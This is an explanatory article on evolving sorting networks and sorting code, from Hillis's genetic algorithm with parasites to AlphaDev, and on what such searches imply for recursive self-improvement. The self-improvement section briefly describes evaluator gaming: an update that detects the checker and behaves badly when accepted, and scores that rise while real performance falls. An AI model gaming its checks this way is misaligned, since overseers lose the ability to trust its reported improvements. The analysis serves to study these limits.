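# Evolving better algorithms automatically, and what it implies for recursive self-improvement

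## How does a program search for a better algorithm?

In automated algorithm discovery, a computer program finds algorithms that people would otherwise have to invent. The program proposes many candidates, tests each one, keeps the best and makes new candidates out of them. In the 1960s, John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, developed an influential method of this kind called the genetic algorithm. By 1990 researchers were using it to design sorting procedures, and more recently they have used language models to write the candidates. AI systems also run on algorithms, so this kind of search might improve AI, including the AI that carries out the search. This possibility is called recursive self-improvement.

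An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as a method for sorting numbers. Before a search can begin, a programmer must define a search space, which is the set of all candidates the program may propose, and an evaluator, which is a program that tests a candidate and returns a score, called its fitness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, stresses that "better" means only what some evaluator defines it to mean. For example, an evaluator that measured only speed would give the top score to a sorting program that returned its input unchanged.

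### Sorting networks

Sorting networks are a good first example because the smallest search spaces fit on a page. *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks* (Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, 2015) gives the standard definition. A comparator network has n channels, each holding one value, and a fixed sequence of comparators (i, j) with i less than j. Each comparator swaps the values on channels i and j if the one on channel i is larger. A comparator network is a sorting network if it puts every possible input in ascending order. The order of comparisons never depends on the data, which suits hardware, and comparators that share no channels can run at the same time.

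To test a network on n inputs, it seems necessary to try every possible ordering of n different numbers. A classical result, the zero-one principle, gives a shortcut: as *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) states it, a network sorts everything if and only if it sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s. The reason is short. Suppose that for some input a network leaves a larger number ahead of a smaller one. Pick a threshold between the two, and rewrite every input number above it as 1 and every other number as 0. Comparators act on order alone, and the rewriting never reverses an order, so the network will leave a 1 ahead of a 0. Any failure on numbers therefore shows up as a failure on 0s and 1s. With 16 inputs the shortcut cuts the tests from about 21 trillion orderings to 65,536 binary sequences. (With three inputs it saves nothing, since there are eight binary sequences and only six orderings.)

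One candidate network on three channels is (1,2), (2,3), (2,3). The last comparator does nothing because it repeats the one before it. The table shows how all eight binary inputs pass through the network, and its last column gives the result if the final comparator is (1,2) instead.

| Input | After (1,2) | After (2,3) | Final comparator (2,3) | Final comparator (1,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 | 000 |
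| 001 | 001 | 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 | 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 011 | 011 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 010 | 001 | 001 | 001 |
| 101 | 011 | 011 | 011 | 011 |
| 110 | 110 | 101 | **101** | 011 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 111 |

The original network sorts seven of the eight sequences and fails on 110. The same fault appears with ordinary numbers. Given 2, 3, 1, the network outputs 2, 1, 3, and a threshold between 1 and 2 turns that input into 110. Changing one comparator repairs the network.

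A natural measure of fitness here is the share of test sequences the network sorts correctly, so the faulty network scores 7/8. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, used a score of this kind for much larger networks, partly because it gives credit for partial solutions. Partial credit makes a search possible. If the only scores were "correct" and "incorrect", all wrong networks would score the same, and the program could not favor one that was nearly right.

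### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, describes the simplest version of the method. It starts with a population, a set of N randomly generated candidates. Suppose N is four and the candidates are these three-comparator networks:

- (1,2), (2,3), (2,3), which sorts 7 of the 8 sequences
- (1,2), (1,3), (1,2), which sorts 6
- (1,3), (1,3), (1,3), which sorts 6
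- (2,3), (2,3), (2,3), which sorts 5

The evaluator scores the candidates, producing the numbers above. The program then selects pairs of parents at random, with better odds for fitter candidates. If the odds are proportional to the scores, the best network has a 7 in 24 chance at each draw and the worst has 5 in 24. The same candidate can be drawn more than once. Weak candidates keep some chance of breeding by design, because a poor network may contain a useful piece.

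Crossover then joins parts of two parents. If the draw picks the top two networks and the program cuts both after the second comparator, swapping the tails produces (1,2), (2,3), (1,2) and (1,2), (1,3), (2,3). Both sort all eight sequences, although neither parent did. This is a lucky draw in a tiny space, but it shows what Holland hoped crossover would do. In *Genetic Algorithms*, he attributes the method's power to its ability to combine candidates that each hold part of a solution.

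Mutation randomly changes a small part of a single candidate. It could replace the last (2,3) in the 7/8 network with (1,2), producing one of the same correct networks without crossover. Two of the six possible single-comparator changes to the 7/8 network repair it. Mutation rates are usually low, and Mitchell gives one change per thousand positions as typical. Holland treats mutation mainly as insurance against every member of the population becoming the same.

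The offspring replace the old population and the cycle repeats. Mitchell puts a typical run at 50 to 500 generations or more. Chance plays a large part and two runs on the same problem usually differ in detail, so researchers often report averages over many runs.

Genetic programming applies this cycle to candidates that are themselves programs. Holland remarks that mating or mutating the text of a FORTRAN program would mostly yield "no program at all", so genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree, with operations such as addition at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of another, and with suitable operations the result still runs, though it may not do anything useful. The edits still take no account of what the code is for, a weakness that later researchers hoped to remove by having a language model write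 the changes.

### Traps and the cost of length

Of the 27 possible three-comparator networks on three channels, six sort correctly. Each of the other 21 has at least one single change that raises its score, so a program that accepted only improvements would always reach a correct network. This is rarely true of larger problems.

A program that accepts only small improvements can get stuck. In one of Mitchell's examples, the task is to find the x between 0 and π that makes x + |sin(32x)| as large as possible. The graph is a rising line with 32 humps on it, each a little higher than the last. A program that starts at x = 1 and takes small upward steps stops at the top of the nearest hump, where the value is about 2.03. The highest value, about 4.09, is on the last hump, but every small step from the program's position lowers the value. Such a point is called a local optimum, meaning that no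 small change improves it, although better candidates exist elsewhere. Hillis met the same problem with sorting networks. Once a run had found a reasonable network, it was hard to make progress "without temporarily making things worse".

A population helps because its members explore several humps at once and crossover can make longer jumps. But if all the members descend from one early success, they can still end up on the same hump.

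Escaping a local optimum by luck takes more attempts as candidates grow. A 60-comparator network on 16 channels has 120 possible comparators at each position, so there are 60 × 119 = 7,140 possible single changes, and a program can test them all. If an improvement requires two particular changes at once, and either alone makes the score worse, there are about 25 million pairs to try. For three simultaneous changes, there are about 58 billion combinations.

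The whole space grows faster still, since Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp count (n(n−1)/2)^k networks with n channels and k comparators. Nine channels and 24 comparators give about 2.25 × 10^37 networks, and each further comparator multiplies the total by 36. With colleagues, they had earlier proved that none of those networks sorts, so nine inputs need 25 comparators. They made the search feasible by discarding candidates that were equivalent to, or no better than, others, but it still took more than ten years of processor time, or about a month on a parallel cluster.

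Testing gets harder as well. The zero-one principle still leaves 2^n sequences to test for n inputs, so each additional input doubles the work of a complete check. Hillis's evaluator could save time by estimating a score from a random sample of tests, but a network that passes the sample may fail on other sequences. Genetic programming has an additional problem called bloat. After some generations, the programs often grow rapidly without getting fitter, and longer programs take more time to run and score.

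### Two kinds of speed-up

When a search finds faster code, it matters how the gain changes as inputs grow. A constant-factor gain is a speed-up by a fixed ratio, such as taking 30 percent less time on both a hundred items and a million. An asymptotic gain increases with the size of the input.

Sorting networks show the difference. The most obvious construction inserts one value at a time and needs n(n−1)/2 comparators. In the 1960s, the engineer Ken Batcher devised a construction that merges sorted halves, and the number of comparators it needs grows roughly as n times the square of log n. At 16 inputs, the obvious construction needs 120 comparators and Batcher's needs 63, a little under a factor of two. At 1,024 inputs, they need 523,776 and 24,063, a factor of about 22, and the ratio keeps rising with more inputs.

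An algorithm with better asymptotic growth can still be worse in practice. In 1983 Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi found sorting networks whose size grows only as n log n, which makes them smaller than Batcher's for large enough n. But the constant factor is so large that the computer scientist Donald Knuth judged Batcher's method much better unless n exceeded the combined memory of all the computers on earth.

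A search over sorting networks of one fixed size cannot by itself produce an asymptotic gain. Finding a 16-input network doesn't show how to build one for 17 inputs or a thousand. Engineers can use the network as a building block in a larger construction, but it saves at most a constant factor there. To find an algorithm that scales better, a search needs candidates that accept inputs of any length and an evaluator that measures whether their advantage grows with input length.

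### From better algorithms to self-improvement

The idea that machines might improve machines predates these experiments. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

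Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at everything, including design. A program that is better only at arranging comparators is not such a machine. The argument also requires each round of improvement to make the next one achievable, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't imply anything about how hard later rounds will be. Whether today's searches are a step towards the process Good described depends a lot on what they improve.

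In the simplest case, a search improves an ordinary algorithm, such as a sorting routine. A better routine helps everyone who sorts data, but it helps the search program only to the extent that the program sorts data itself. If sorting takes one percent of the program's running time, a routine that took no time would make the search about one percent faster, without improving its proposals.

A search can also improve a part of how AI is built, such as a GPU kernel (a low-level routine that runs one operation on an AI chip), a training method or the layout of a chip. Chen and colleagues say that discoveries by FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems in which a language model writes candidate programs, feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. These gains could indirectly improve the search itself, since cheaper training may lead to a better language model, which may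 then propose better candidates.

Finally, a search can try to improve the search program itself, including the rule for choosing parents, the way it makes changes, or even the evaluator. This is the closest to what Good described, and it is rare. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), which surveys 45 self-improving systems, reports that the component producing the improvements is almost always a fixed program, so that "the loop improves the system but nothing improves the loop". Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish bounded self-refinement, which uses a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed describe bounded self-refinement.

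Success with sorting networks is weak evidence about this last target, mainly because search programs are much harder to evaluate. Checking a 16-input network takes 65,536 tests, which run in a fraction of a second and give a definite result. The fitness of a search program is the quality of the algorithms it goes on to find, so measuring it requires running whole searches, and repeating them because results vary by chance. Comparing two versions of a search program on ten problems, with 20 one-hour runs of each version per problem, takes 400 hours. Even then, a change that helps on those ten problems may do nothing on others.

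Checking proposed updates to a program also has a limit in principle. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that in the fully general case, no checker that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. This is because proposals can refer to the checker. A proposal could, for instance, run the checker on its own code and perform badly exactly when the checker accepts it. The limit remains even if the checker makes random choices or is hidden from whatever makes the proposals. Restricting the tests and the number of proposals to fixed, finite amounts makes correct checking possible, but only with respect to the restricted score. The paper also shows that accepted updates can raise that score in every round while the program's true performance falls.

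## What sorting methods have genetic algorithms found?

Genetic algorithms have matched the best human-designed sorting networks at sizes up to 16 inputs, and have beaten them at 13 inputs and at several sizes above 16. They have also found working methods that sort any number of items, but these scale worse than the methods people already had. Genetic algorithms were more useful for combining existing sorting algorithms and tuning the result to a particular computer.

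### Hillis's experiment

W. Daniel Hillis ran the best-known search of this kind at Thinking Machines Corporation, on a computer with 65,536 small processors. He chose networks with 16 inputs. As Hillis recounts, R. C. Bose and R. J. Nelson published a general method in 1962 that needed 65 comparators at this size, and they conjectured that this was the minimum. In 1964 Batcher, and independently Robert Floyd and Knuth, found a network with 63. Many people thought that was the minimum until G. Shapiro found one with 62 in 1969. Later that year M. W. Green designed one with 60.

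Hillis's program worked with short networks and used the partial-credit score to find the ones that sorted best. He decided against keeping only correct networks and trying to shorten them, because almost any random change to a correct network breaks it.

It may be easier to reach a correct 60-comparator network by trimming a longer correct one than by repairing a faulty one of the right length. Hillis therefore gave each candidate two copies of its instructions, as animals have two copies of each chromosome. Each copy named a comparator for each of 60 positions. If the copies agreed at a position, the network got one comparator there, and if they differed, it got both. Networks could thus have from 60 to 120 comparators.

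The evaluator did not reward short networks, but the successful ones tended to be short anyway. A parent passes on only one comparator from each position, so if a network relied on both comparators at some position, its offspring often lacked one they needed. Networks without such dependencies produced working offspring more reliably.

In each generation, the evaluator scored 65,536 candidates and the program discarded the worse half. The program arranged the candidates on a two-dimensional grid whose opposite edges joined up, and each survivor mated with one nearby. Each parent passed on a mixture of its two copies, made by cutting them at random points and joining the pieces. Mutation then changed about one site in a thousand, and the offspring replaced their parents. A run lasted up to 5,000 generations, so the evaluator scored up to about 330 million candidates.

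Hillis used the grid so that separate regions could develop different designs, and they did. But the population usually stopped improving after one good design, or a few equally good ones, appeared early and spread to make up most of it. Where two designs met, crosses between them didn't work, so a strip of failed offspring kept them apart. The best network from these runs had 65 comparators, the same number as Bose and Nelson's method uses.

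### Parasites

Local optima were part of the problem. Hillis also noticed that after a few generations nearly all the surviving networks passed nearly all the tests, so the tests barely distinguished between them. So he evolved the tests as well.

He put a second population on the same grid. Each member, which he called a parasite, was a set of 10 to 20 test cases. A network's fitness depended on how many of the local parasite's cases it sorted, and the parasite's fitness was the number the network got wrong. The parasites went through the same cycle of selection, crossover and mutation as the networks.

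Suppose a network that fails on 10 of the 65,536 binary sequences takes over a region of the grid. It will pass a random sample of 20 sequences about 99.7 percent of the time, so random tests rarely lower its fitness. But a parasite that includes one of those ten sequences outscores its neighbors and spreads. The flawed network's fitness then drops throughout the region, and a repaired version or a different design can overtake it. The more common a flawed network becomes, the more parasites adapt to it. Hillis reports that runs with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with parasites showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

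Parasites also reduced the amount of testing needed. Running 65,536 candidates on all 65,536 binary sequences (the numbers match by coincidence) would take 4.3 billion runs per generation. With parasites, each candidate faced at most 20 cases, so a generation took at most about 1.3 million runs.

The best network from the runs with parasites had 61 comparators, fewer than Batcher's and Shapiro's but one more than Green's. Hillis says these runs were consistently better and faster than the others, but he gives only the best size for each method. He doesn't report how many runs he made or compare the methods using the same amount of computation, so the parasite runs may have done better partly because they could go on for longer.

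Parasites can also become too strong. Cartlidge and Bullock study this problem in *Learning lessons from the common cold*. If every parasite defeats every network, all the networks have the same score, so selection can't favor any of them and both populations drift. Their remedy was to give a parasite its highest fitness when the networks still won 25 percent of the time. In tests on 13-input networks, with 30 runs per setting, this clearly helped populations of 25, but the benefit shrank at 50 and again at 100. This fits their explanation, because a larger population is more likely to contain a network that can win. Hillis used 65,536 candidates, so he probably had little trouble with this.

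### The human head start

Most of the smallest known 16-input networks began with the same 32 comparators, so Hillis started every candidate with those, which make up more than half of a good human design. He filled only the remaining positions at random, and mutation could still change the 32.

With 120 possible comparators at each position, 60 positions allow 120^60 networks, or about 10^125. Filling only 28 positions still leaves 120^28 choices, or about 10^58, which is far more than any computer could try.

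Even this comparison understates the help, because the opening comparators do most of the sorting. With four inputs, for example, the comparators (1,2), (3,4), (1,3) and (2,4) turn the 16 possible binary sequences into six: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1111. Five of these are in order, and one more comparator, (2,3), fixes 0101. The opening of Green's network extends this pattern to 16 inputs, with four rounds of eight comparators. It turns the 65,536 possible binary sequences into 168, of which 17 are already in order, so the rest of the network has to sort only the other 151.

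Green needed 28 comparators to complete the network. If Hillis's best network kept its original opening, evolution needed 29. That is respectable for a program with no theory of sorting, but it is much weaker evidence of invention than evolving a 61-comparator network from scratch would have been.

### Records after 1990

In 1995 Hugues Juillé used an evolutionary search to find a 13-input sorting network with 45 comparators, one fewer than the best human design. This was the first time evolution had clearly beaten human designers, and nobody has found a smaller 13-input network since.

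Other searches rediscovered known networks. Koza, Bennett and colleagues (1997), in *Evolving Sorting Networks using Genetic Programming and Rapidly Reconfigurable Field-Programmable Gate Arrays*, tested candidate networks directly in hardware, using a chip whose circuits software can rewire. They evolved a seven-input network with 16 comparators, two fewer than in a 1962 patent. Floyd and Knuth had already found a 16-comparator network for seven inputs and proved that none is smaller. In 2005, Choi and Moon added a repair step to a genetic algorithm and found some of the best known 16-input networks on an ordinary PC. Earlier searches had used supercomputers to get comparable results, according to a survey in Bidlo and Dobeš (2019), *Evolutionary Development of Growing Generic Sorting Networks by Means of Rewriting Systems*.

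*Evolving Minimal-Size Sorting Networks* (Valsalam and Miikkulainen, 2011) uses symmetry to narrow the search for larger networks. A finished sorting network gives the same output if two of its inputs trade places, while an unfinished one may not. The program adds comparators in stages that each create more symmetry, which splits one long search into a series of shorter ones. Choosing the comparators that create the most symmetry immediately can require extra comparators later, so the program uses evolution to learn which early choices lead to small finished networks.

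The table compares their results with the best sizes they knew of beforehand and with the records in Dobbelaere's list, *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*.

| Inputs | Best before | Evolved with symmetry, 2011 | Listed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 56 | 57 | 56 |
| 16 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 17 | 73 | 71 | 71 |
| 18 | 80 | 78 | 77 |
| 19 | 88 | 86 | 85 |
| 20 | 93 | 92 | 91 |
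| 21 | 103 | 103 | 99 |
| 22 | 110 | 108 | 106 |
| 23 | 118 | 118 | 114 |
| 24 | 123 | 125 | 120 |

Valsalam and Miikkulainen found networks with fewer comparators than the earlier ones for five input counts, but their networks for 15 and 24 inputs needed more. One of the five improvements is doubtful, since Dobbelaere credits the 71-comparator network for 17 inputs to work by Baddar in 2009. SorterHunter, Dobbelaere's evolutionary search program, found the current record networks for 18 to 29 inputs.

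These wins came at sizes where the human designs were weakest. At 16 inputs, where Green had built a network by hand, evolution only matched his result. Above 16, Valsalam and Miikkulainen note, the only human designs were merges of smaller networks. The improvements are also small. From 17 to 24 inputs, the record networks listed are 2 to 4 percent smaller than the earlier ones in the table.

Human-designed openings are still in use. *Depth-13 Sorting Networks for 28 Channels* (2025) aims for speed in parallel hardware, which depends on the number of layers, or groups of comparators that can run at the same time. Its 28-input network has 13 layers, compared with 14 in Dobbelaere's list. The search builds partly on 12-input openings. A program enumerated five-layer openings with mirror symmetry and discarded the redundant ones, leaving 2,164. The search uses the four that leave the fewest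 possible outputs. Doing the same for 16 inputs would have taken too much computation, so the paper uses the first five layers of an existing network by David Van Voorhis.

### Proving that a network is the smallest

A genetic algorithm returns the best sorting network it has found, which may not be the smallest possible. Proving that a network is the smallest requires ruling out every smaller one. Floyd and Knuth did this for up to eight inputs in the 1960s. According to Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp, the number of possibilities then blocked further progress for about fifty years.

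Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2014) settled the next two sizes in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)*. They proved that nine inputs need 25 comparators, so a network Floyd had found in 1964 was the smallest possible. The answer for ten inputs followed from Van Voorhis's earlier proof that the minimum for n inputs exceeds the minimum for n − 1 by at least log₂ n, rounded up. For ten inputs that is four, so a network needs at least 29 comparators, and Waksman had found one with 29 in 1969.

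*An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) added two more sizes. Harder's program works with the sets of binary sequences that an unfinished network can output. In the four-input example, the first four comparators leave a set of six sequences, and sorting that set takes one more comparator. For any unsorted set, the program can try each possible next comparator, work out how many more comparators each resulting set needs, and take the smallest total. Many different choices of early comparators lead to the same set, or to sets that differ only in how the channels are numbered, so the program can reuse earlier results. Harder also extended Van Voorhis's result to these sets, which let the program skip large parts of the search.

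The smallest sorting network for 11 inputs has 35 comparators. Van Voorhis's bound then gives at least 39 for 12 inputs, and a 39-comparator network already existed, so 39 is the minimum. A bug could easily go unnoticed in a program as complicated as Harder's, so Harder had the program write out a derivation of the lower bound for 11 inputs. A much simpler program, formally proved correct, then checked every step.

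Harder observes that in every case settled so far, the smallest sorting network already known turned out to be optimal. People had found all of these networks by 1969, so evolution could not have found smaller ones for up to 12 inputs.

### The record for 16 inputs

The smallest known 16-input network still has 60 comparators, as it did in 1969. Dobbelaere lists a lower bound of 57, so the minimum is between 57 and 60. His own computer search also found a 60-comparator network, and its last three layers are identical to those in Green's.

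Several searches have stopped at 60, which is some evidence that it is the minimum, but not very strong evidence. These searches often share the same opening, so they could all miss the smaller networks if those begin differently. Experts were also wrong that 65 and 63 were the minimum, and the best human network for 13 inputs stood for decades before Juillé's search beat it.

A recent search for 31-input sorting networks gives indirect evidence that the 16-input record of 60 comparators has held. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reports an October 2026 run in which AI agents chose this problem, wrote the evaluator and carried out the search without human help. They tied the 31-input record of 180 comparators, at a cost of $7.59 in model usage. That record uses Batcher's method of merging sorted lists, with 64 comparators merging the outputs of a 15-input network of 56 comparators and a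 16-input network of 60. A 16-input network of 59 comparators would have reduced the 31-input record to 179.

Using a better small network as a building block shrinks a large network only slightly. Batcher's construction for 1,024 inputs contains 64 blocks that each sort 16 values with 63 comparators. Replacing these blocks with Green's saves 192 comparators out of 24,063, or 0.8 percent.

### Methods for any number of items

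Bidlo and Dobeš evolved rules for growing sorting networks, to look for a method that works at every size. Each candidate is a starting string of symbols and some rules for replacing parts of it. A program reads the string from left to right as instructions for building a network. The symbols U and D move a pointer up or down one channel, and a digit from 1 to 4 adds a comparator between the current channel and the channel that number of places below it. Applying the rules produces a new string, which adds comparators and extends the network to more inputs.

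The evaluator grew each candidate's network three times and counted the correct output bits over all binary inputs. Once every bit was correct, a candidate scored better if it used fewer comparators and had less delay. Each experiment consisted of 120 runs of 12 hours. Bidlo and Dobeš then grew the successful networks four more times and treated a rule as general if its networks still sorted correctly. This is good evidence that a rule works for every size, but not a proof.

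Their best solution has a single rule and adds four inputs per step. Removing comparators that never swap anything leaves a network with 187 comparators for 26 inputs. Their other evolved rules needed between 218 and 247 comparators for 26 inputs. The smallest known network designed specifically for 26 inputs has 138.

Each step of this rule replaces the symbol S with a longer string that contains one S, so the string grows by the same amount each time. The first three steps add 11, 19 and 27 useful comparators, an increase of eight per step. If that pattern continues, the network has 4t² + 7t + 1 comparators after t steps, which gives exactly the reported 187 at 26 inputs. That is roughly n²/4 comparators for n inputs, about half of what the obvious insertion method requires. At 1,026 inputs the evolved rule would need about 264,000 comparators, about eleven times as many as Batcher's construction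 needs for 1,024.

The search found a general method that improved on the simplest human one by a constant factor. It didn't find anything like Batcher's merging method. The representation made that unlikely, because each step could only extend the existing network by a few inputs, and no comparator could connect channels more than four apart.

Genetic programming can evolve ordinary sorting programs, with loops and comparisons that depend on the data. Kinnear (1993), in *Generality and Difficulty in Genetic Programming*, evolved programs that sort lists of any length. When Kinnear made shorter programs score higher, the search produced programs that were shorter and much more likely to work on lists outside the tests, probably because a short program has no room for a separate trick for each test list. The evolved programs used simple repeated passes, much like bubble sort, so their running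 time grows with the square of the list's length, far faster than that of merge sort, which dates from the 1940s.

*Optimizing Sorting with Genetic Algorithms* (Li, Garzarán and Padua, 2005) searched for the best way to combine good existing algorithms. Some of the building blocks split the data around a chosen value, as quicksort does, by position, as merge sort does, or by the digits of the numbers. Others selected the next step based on how much data there was or how varied it was. The genetic algorithm arranged these blocks into a tree and adjusted their settings. Every block preserves correctness, so every valid tree does too, and the evaluation could focus on running time.

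The best routine was on average 26 percent faster than IBM's ESSL library on IBM's Power3 processor and 62 percent faster on its successor, the Power4. This was a larger practical gain than any of the later sorting-network records, and it came from fitting known methods to a machine and its data. AlphaDev, a later system from Google DeepMind, searched at a finer level, among the individual machine instructions of short sorting routines. A speed-up found by timing code on one processor may shrink or disappear on another, so a library for many machines may need a separate search for each.

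## How much faster did machine-found sorting code become?

AlphaDev's routines sorted five numbers in about 60 to 80 percent less time than the code they replaced in a widely used C++ library. On lists of more than 250,000 numbers, they saved less than 3 percent. Most of the gain on short lists came from sorting networks, a known technique that the library did not yet use. AlphaDev's routines took about 4 to 6 percent less time than human-written routines that already used sorting networks.

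### Writing a program one instruction at a time

Programmers usually write in a language such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into instructions for the processor. Each instruction does one small thing, such as comparing two numbers or copying a number between registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. AlphaDev skips the compiler and builds a sorting routine directly from these instructions.

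*Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) treats writing a sorting program as a single-player game. The state of the game consists of the program written so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on a set of test inputs. Each move adds one instruction to the end of the program. Fixed rules exclude illegal or pointless moves, such as two comparisons in a row. After each move, the evaluator runs the program on the test inputs and gives a reward for correct output and for speed, which it measures either by counting instructions or by timing the program.

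AlphaDev picks its moves with a neural network and a tree search, a combination DeepMind had already used to play chess and Go. The network estimates how promising each possible next instruction is and how much reward the finished program will earn. The tree search uses these estimates to try out many continuations, focusing on the ones that look best. Training then adjusts the network so that its first estimates come closer to the search's choices, and later games start from better guesses. Learning from rewards is called reinforcement learning.

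AlphaDev starts every game from an empty program, and only its network carries anything over from one game to the next. Unlike a genetic algorithm, it keeps no population and never joins parts of two programs. Training took up to two days on as many as 16 cores of Google's AI chips, while up to 512 copies of the player ran on other chips.

### The swap move

AlphaDev had to beat human-written routines that implemented sorting networks. Each comparator in a network takes four instructions. One copies a value to a spare register so it isn't lost, one compares the two values, and two conditional moves swap them if they are out of order. Each item also needs one instruction to load it from memory and one to store it. A three-item network with three comparators therefore takes 3 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 18 instructions.

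| Items | Comparators | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 46 | 42 |

The saving on three items comes from a trick that Mankowitz and colleagues call the swap move. To sort three values A, B and C, the first comparator puts B and C in order, so B ≤ C. The network then compares A with C, and the smaller of those with B, so its first output is the smallest of all three. But since B ≤ C, the smallest value is just the smaller of A and B, and the routine can compute that instead.

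The C++ library of LLVM, an open-source compiler project, now includes this step. The table follows it on the input 3, 2, 1.

| Step | A | B | C | Spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first comparator has ordered B and C | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Copy A to the spare register | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C is smaller than A, so copy C to the spare register and A to C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| The spare value is not smaller than B, so copy B to A and the spare value to B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

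In the ordinary network, the second comparator leaves the smaller of A and C in register A, and the third must copy that value to the spare register before overwriting register A. Here the value is already in the spare register, so the routine needs one fewer copy.

The shortcut fails without the guarantee that B ≤ C. If the routine skipped the first comparator and started with 3, 2, 1 in A, B and C, the spare register would end up with 1 and C with 3. Because 1 is smaller than B, the last step would leave A and B unchanged, and the output would be 3, 2, 3.

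Mankowitz and Michi (2023), in *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms*, compared saving one copy instruction to "move 37", a surprising move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. The comparison is generous for such a small change, but the saving is real, and standard compilers miss it. Ullrich and Hack (2024) explain in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that finding it requires reasoning about which value can be the smallest.

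### Lists of varying length

AlphaDev also wrote routines that accept any list up to a maximum length. The human-written versions check the length and then run a separate sorting network for each length. AlphaDev's routine for lists of up to four items works differently. If there are more than two items, it sorts the first three and then, if there is a fourth, puts it in its place.

| Maximum length | Instructions, human | Instructions, AlphaDev | Reduction in measured time |
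|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 21 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 66 | 37 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 115 | 63 | 5.8% |

The instruction counts and the times come from separate searches, one for the shortest program and one for the fastest, because short programs are not always fast. Among routines that sort a fixed number of items, length and running time were almost perfectly correlated (at least 0.98). Among routines that sort up to five items, the correlation was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster.

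Such short programs are hard to time because other activity on a machine can slow them down. Mankowitz and colleagues ran the finished routines on 100 machines and took the fifth percentile of the times, assuming that most disturbances only add time. During the search, the network predicted running times, so AlphaDev had to time fewer than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated.

### Where the 70 percent came from

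DeepMind announced that the new routines made LLVM's sorting library up to 70 percent faster on short sequences. The baseline was the library's previous functions for three, four and five items, which were not sorting networks. Those functions used branches, points where the program takes one path or another depending on a comparison. Processors predict which path a program will take and start work on it early, but on random data they often predict wrong and have to discard that work. Sorting networks avoid this wasted work because they have no branches.

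In a supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues report how much time the new functions saved on three processors. These are the results for 32-bit integers:

| Items sorted | Intel | ARM | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 51% | 60% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 70% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | no significant change |

AlphaDev found no four-item sort shorter than the standard network, yet the library's four-item sort still took 58 to 70 percent less time. The library could have achieved nearly all of that gain by adopting the standard network. The swap move also helped for three and five items, but it removes only one instruction each time, so it probably accounts for a small part of the total gain.

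AlphaDev similarly sped up a routine that decodes numbers in Protocol Buffers, Google's format for storing and sending data. Its version took about a third as long as the human one. Unlike the human version, it had no branches, though AlphaDev also found a way to combine two of the operations into one instruction.

The gain shrinks on long lists because the small sorts take up little of the total time. The library sorts a long list by repeatedly splitting it around a chosen value, and it uses the small sorts only on short pieces, so speeding them up improves the total time by only a constant factor. If they take 3 percent of the total time, cutting their time by 60 percent saves 1.8 percent of the total.

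The announced 1.7 percent improvement for sequences above 250,000 items matches the ARM result for 32-bit integers. Across all three processors and three number types, sorting 262,144 items took between 2.8 percent less time and 1.2 percent more, and about 0.9 percent less on average. The slowdown was for floating-point numbers on the Intel chip.

The choice of baseline matters just as much in later tests. Aly, Jensen and ElAarag (2025), in *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks*, put AlphaDev's routines for six to eight items inside merge sort and made it 1.5 to 2 times as fast on random lists. But the ordinary merge sort they compared it with divided lists down to single items, which is slow, so any good routine for short lists would have helped. In quicksort, the same three routines made almost no difference on random lists. The best combination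 they tried in quicksort was about 1.25 times as fast at 10,000 items, and its advantage shrank on longer lists.

### Comparison with random search

Mankowitz and colleagues also built a random search, AlphaDev-S, to see how much reinforcement learning contributed. AlphaDev-S makes random changes to a single program, such as swapping two instructions or replacing one. It usually keeps a change that lowers a combined penalty for errors and length.

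AlphaDev-S had at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev. Starting from an empty program, it failed to find the shortest routines for lists of fixed length and found no working routine for lists of varying length. In the worst case it tried 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev never needed more than 12 million. The difference in total computation is smaller than the difference in these counts, because AlphaDev runs a neural network and a tree search to choose each instruction, while AlphaDev-S makes random changes, which take almost no computation.

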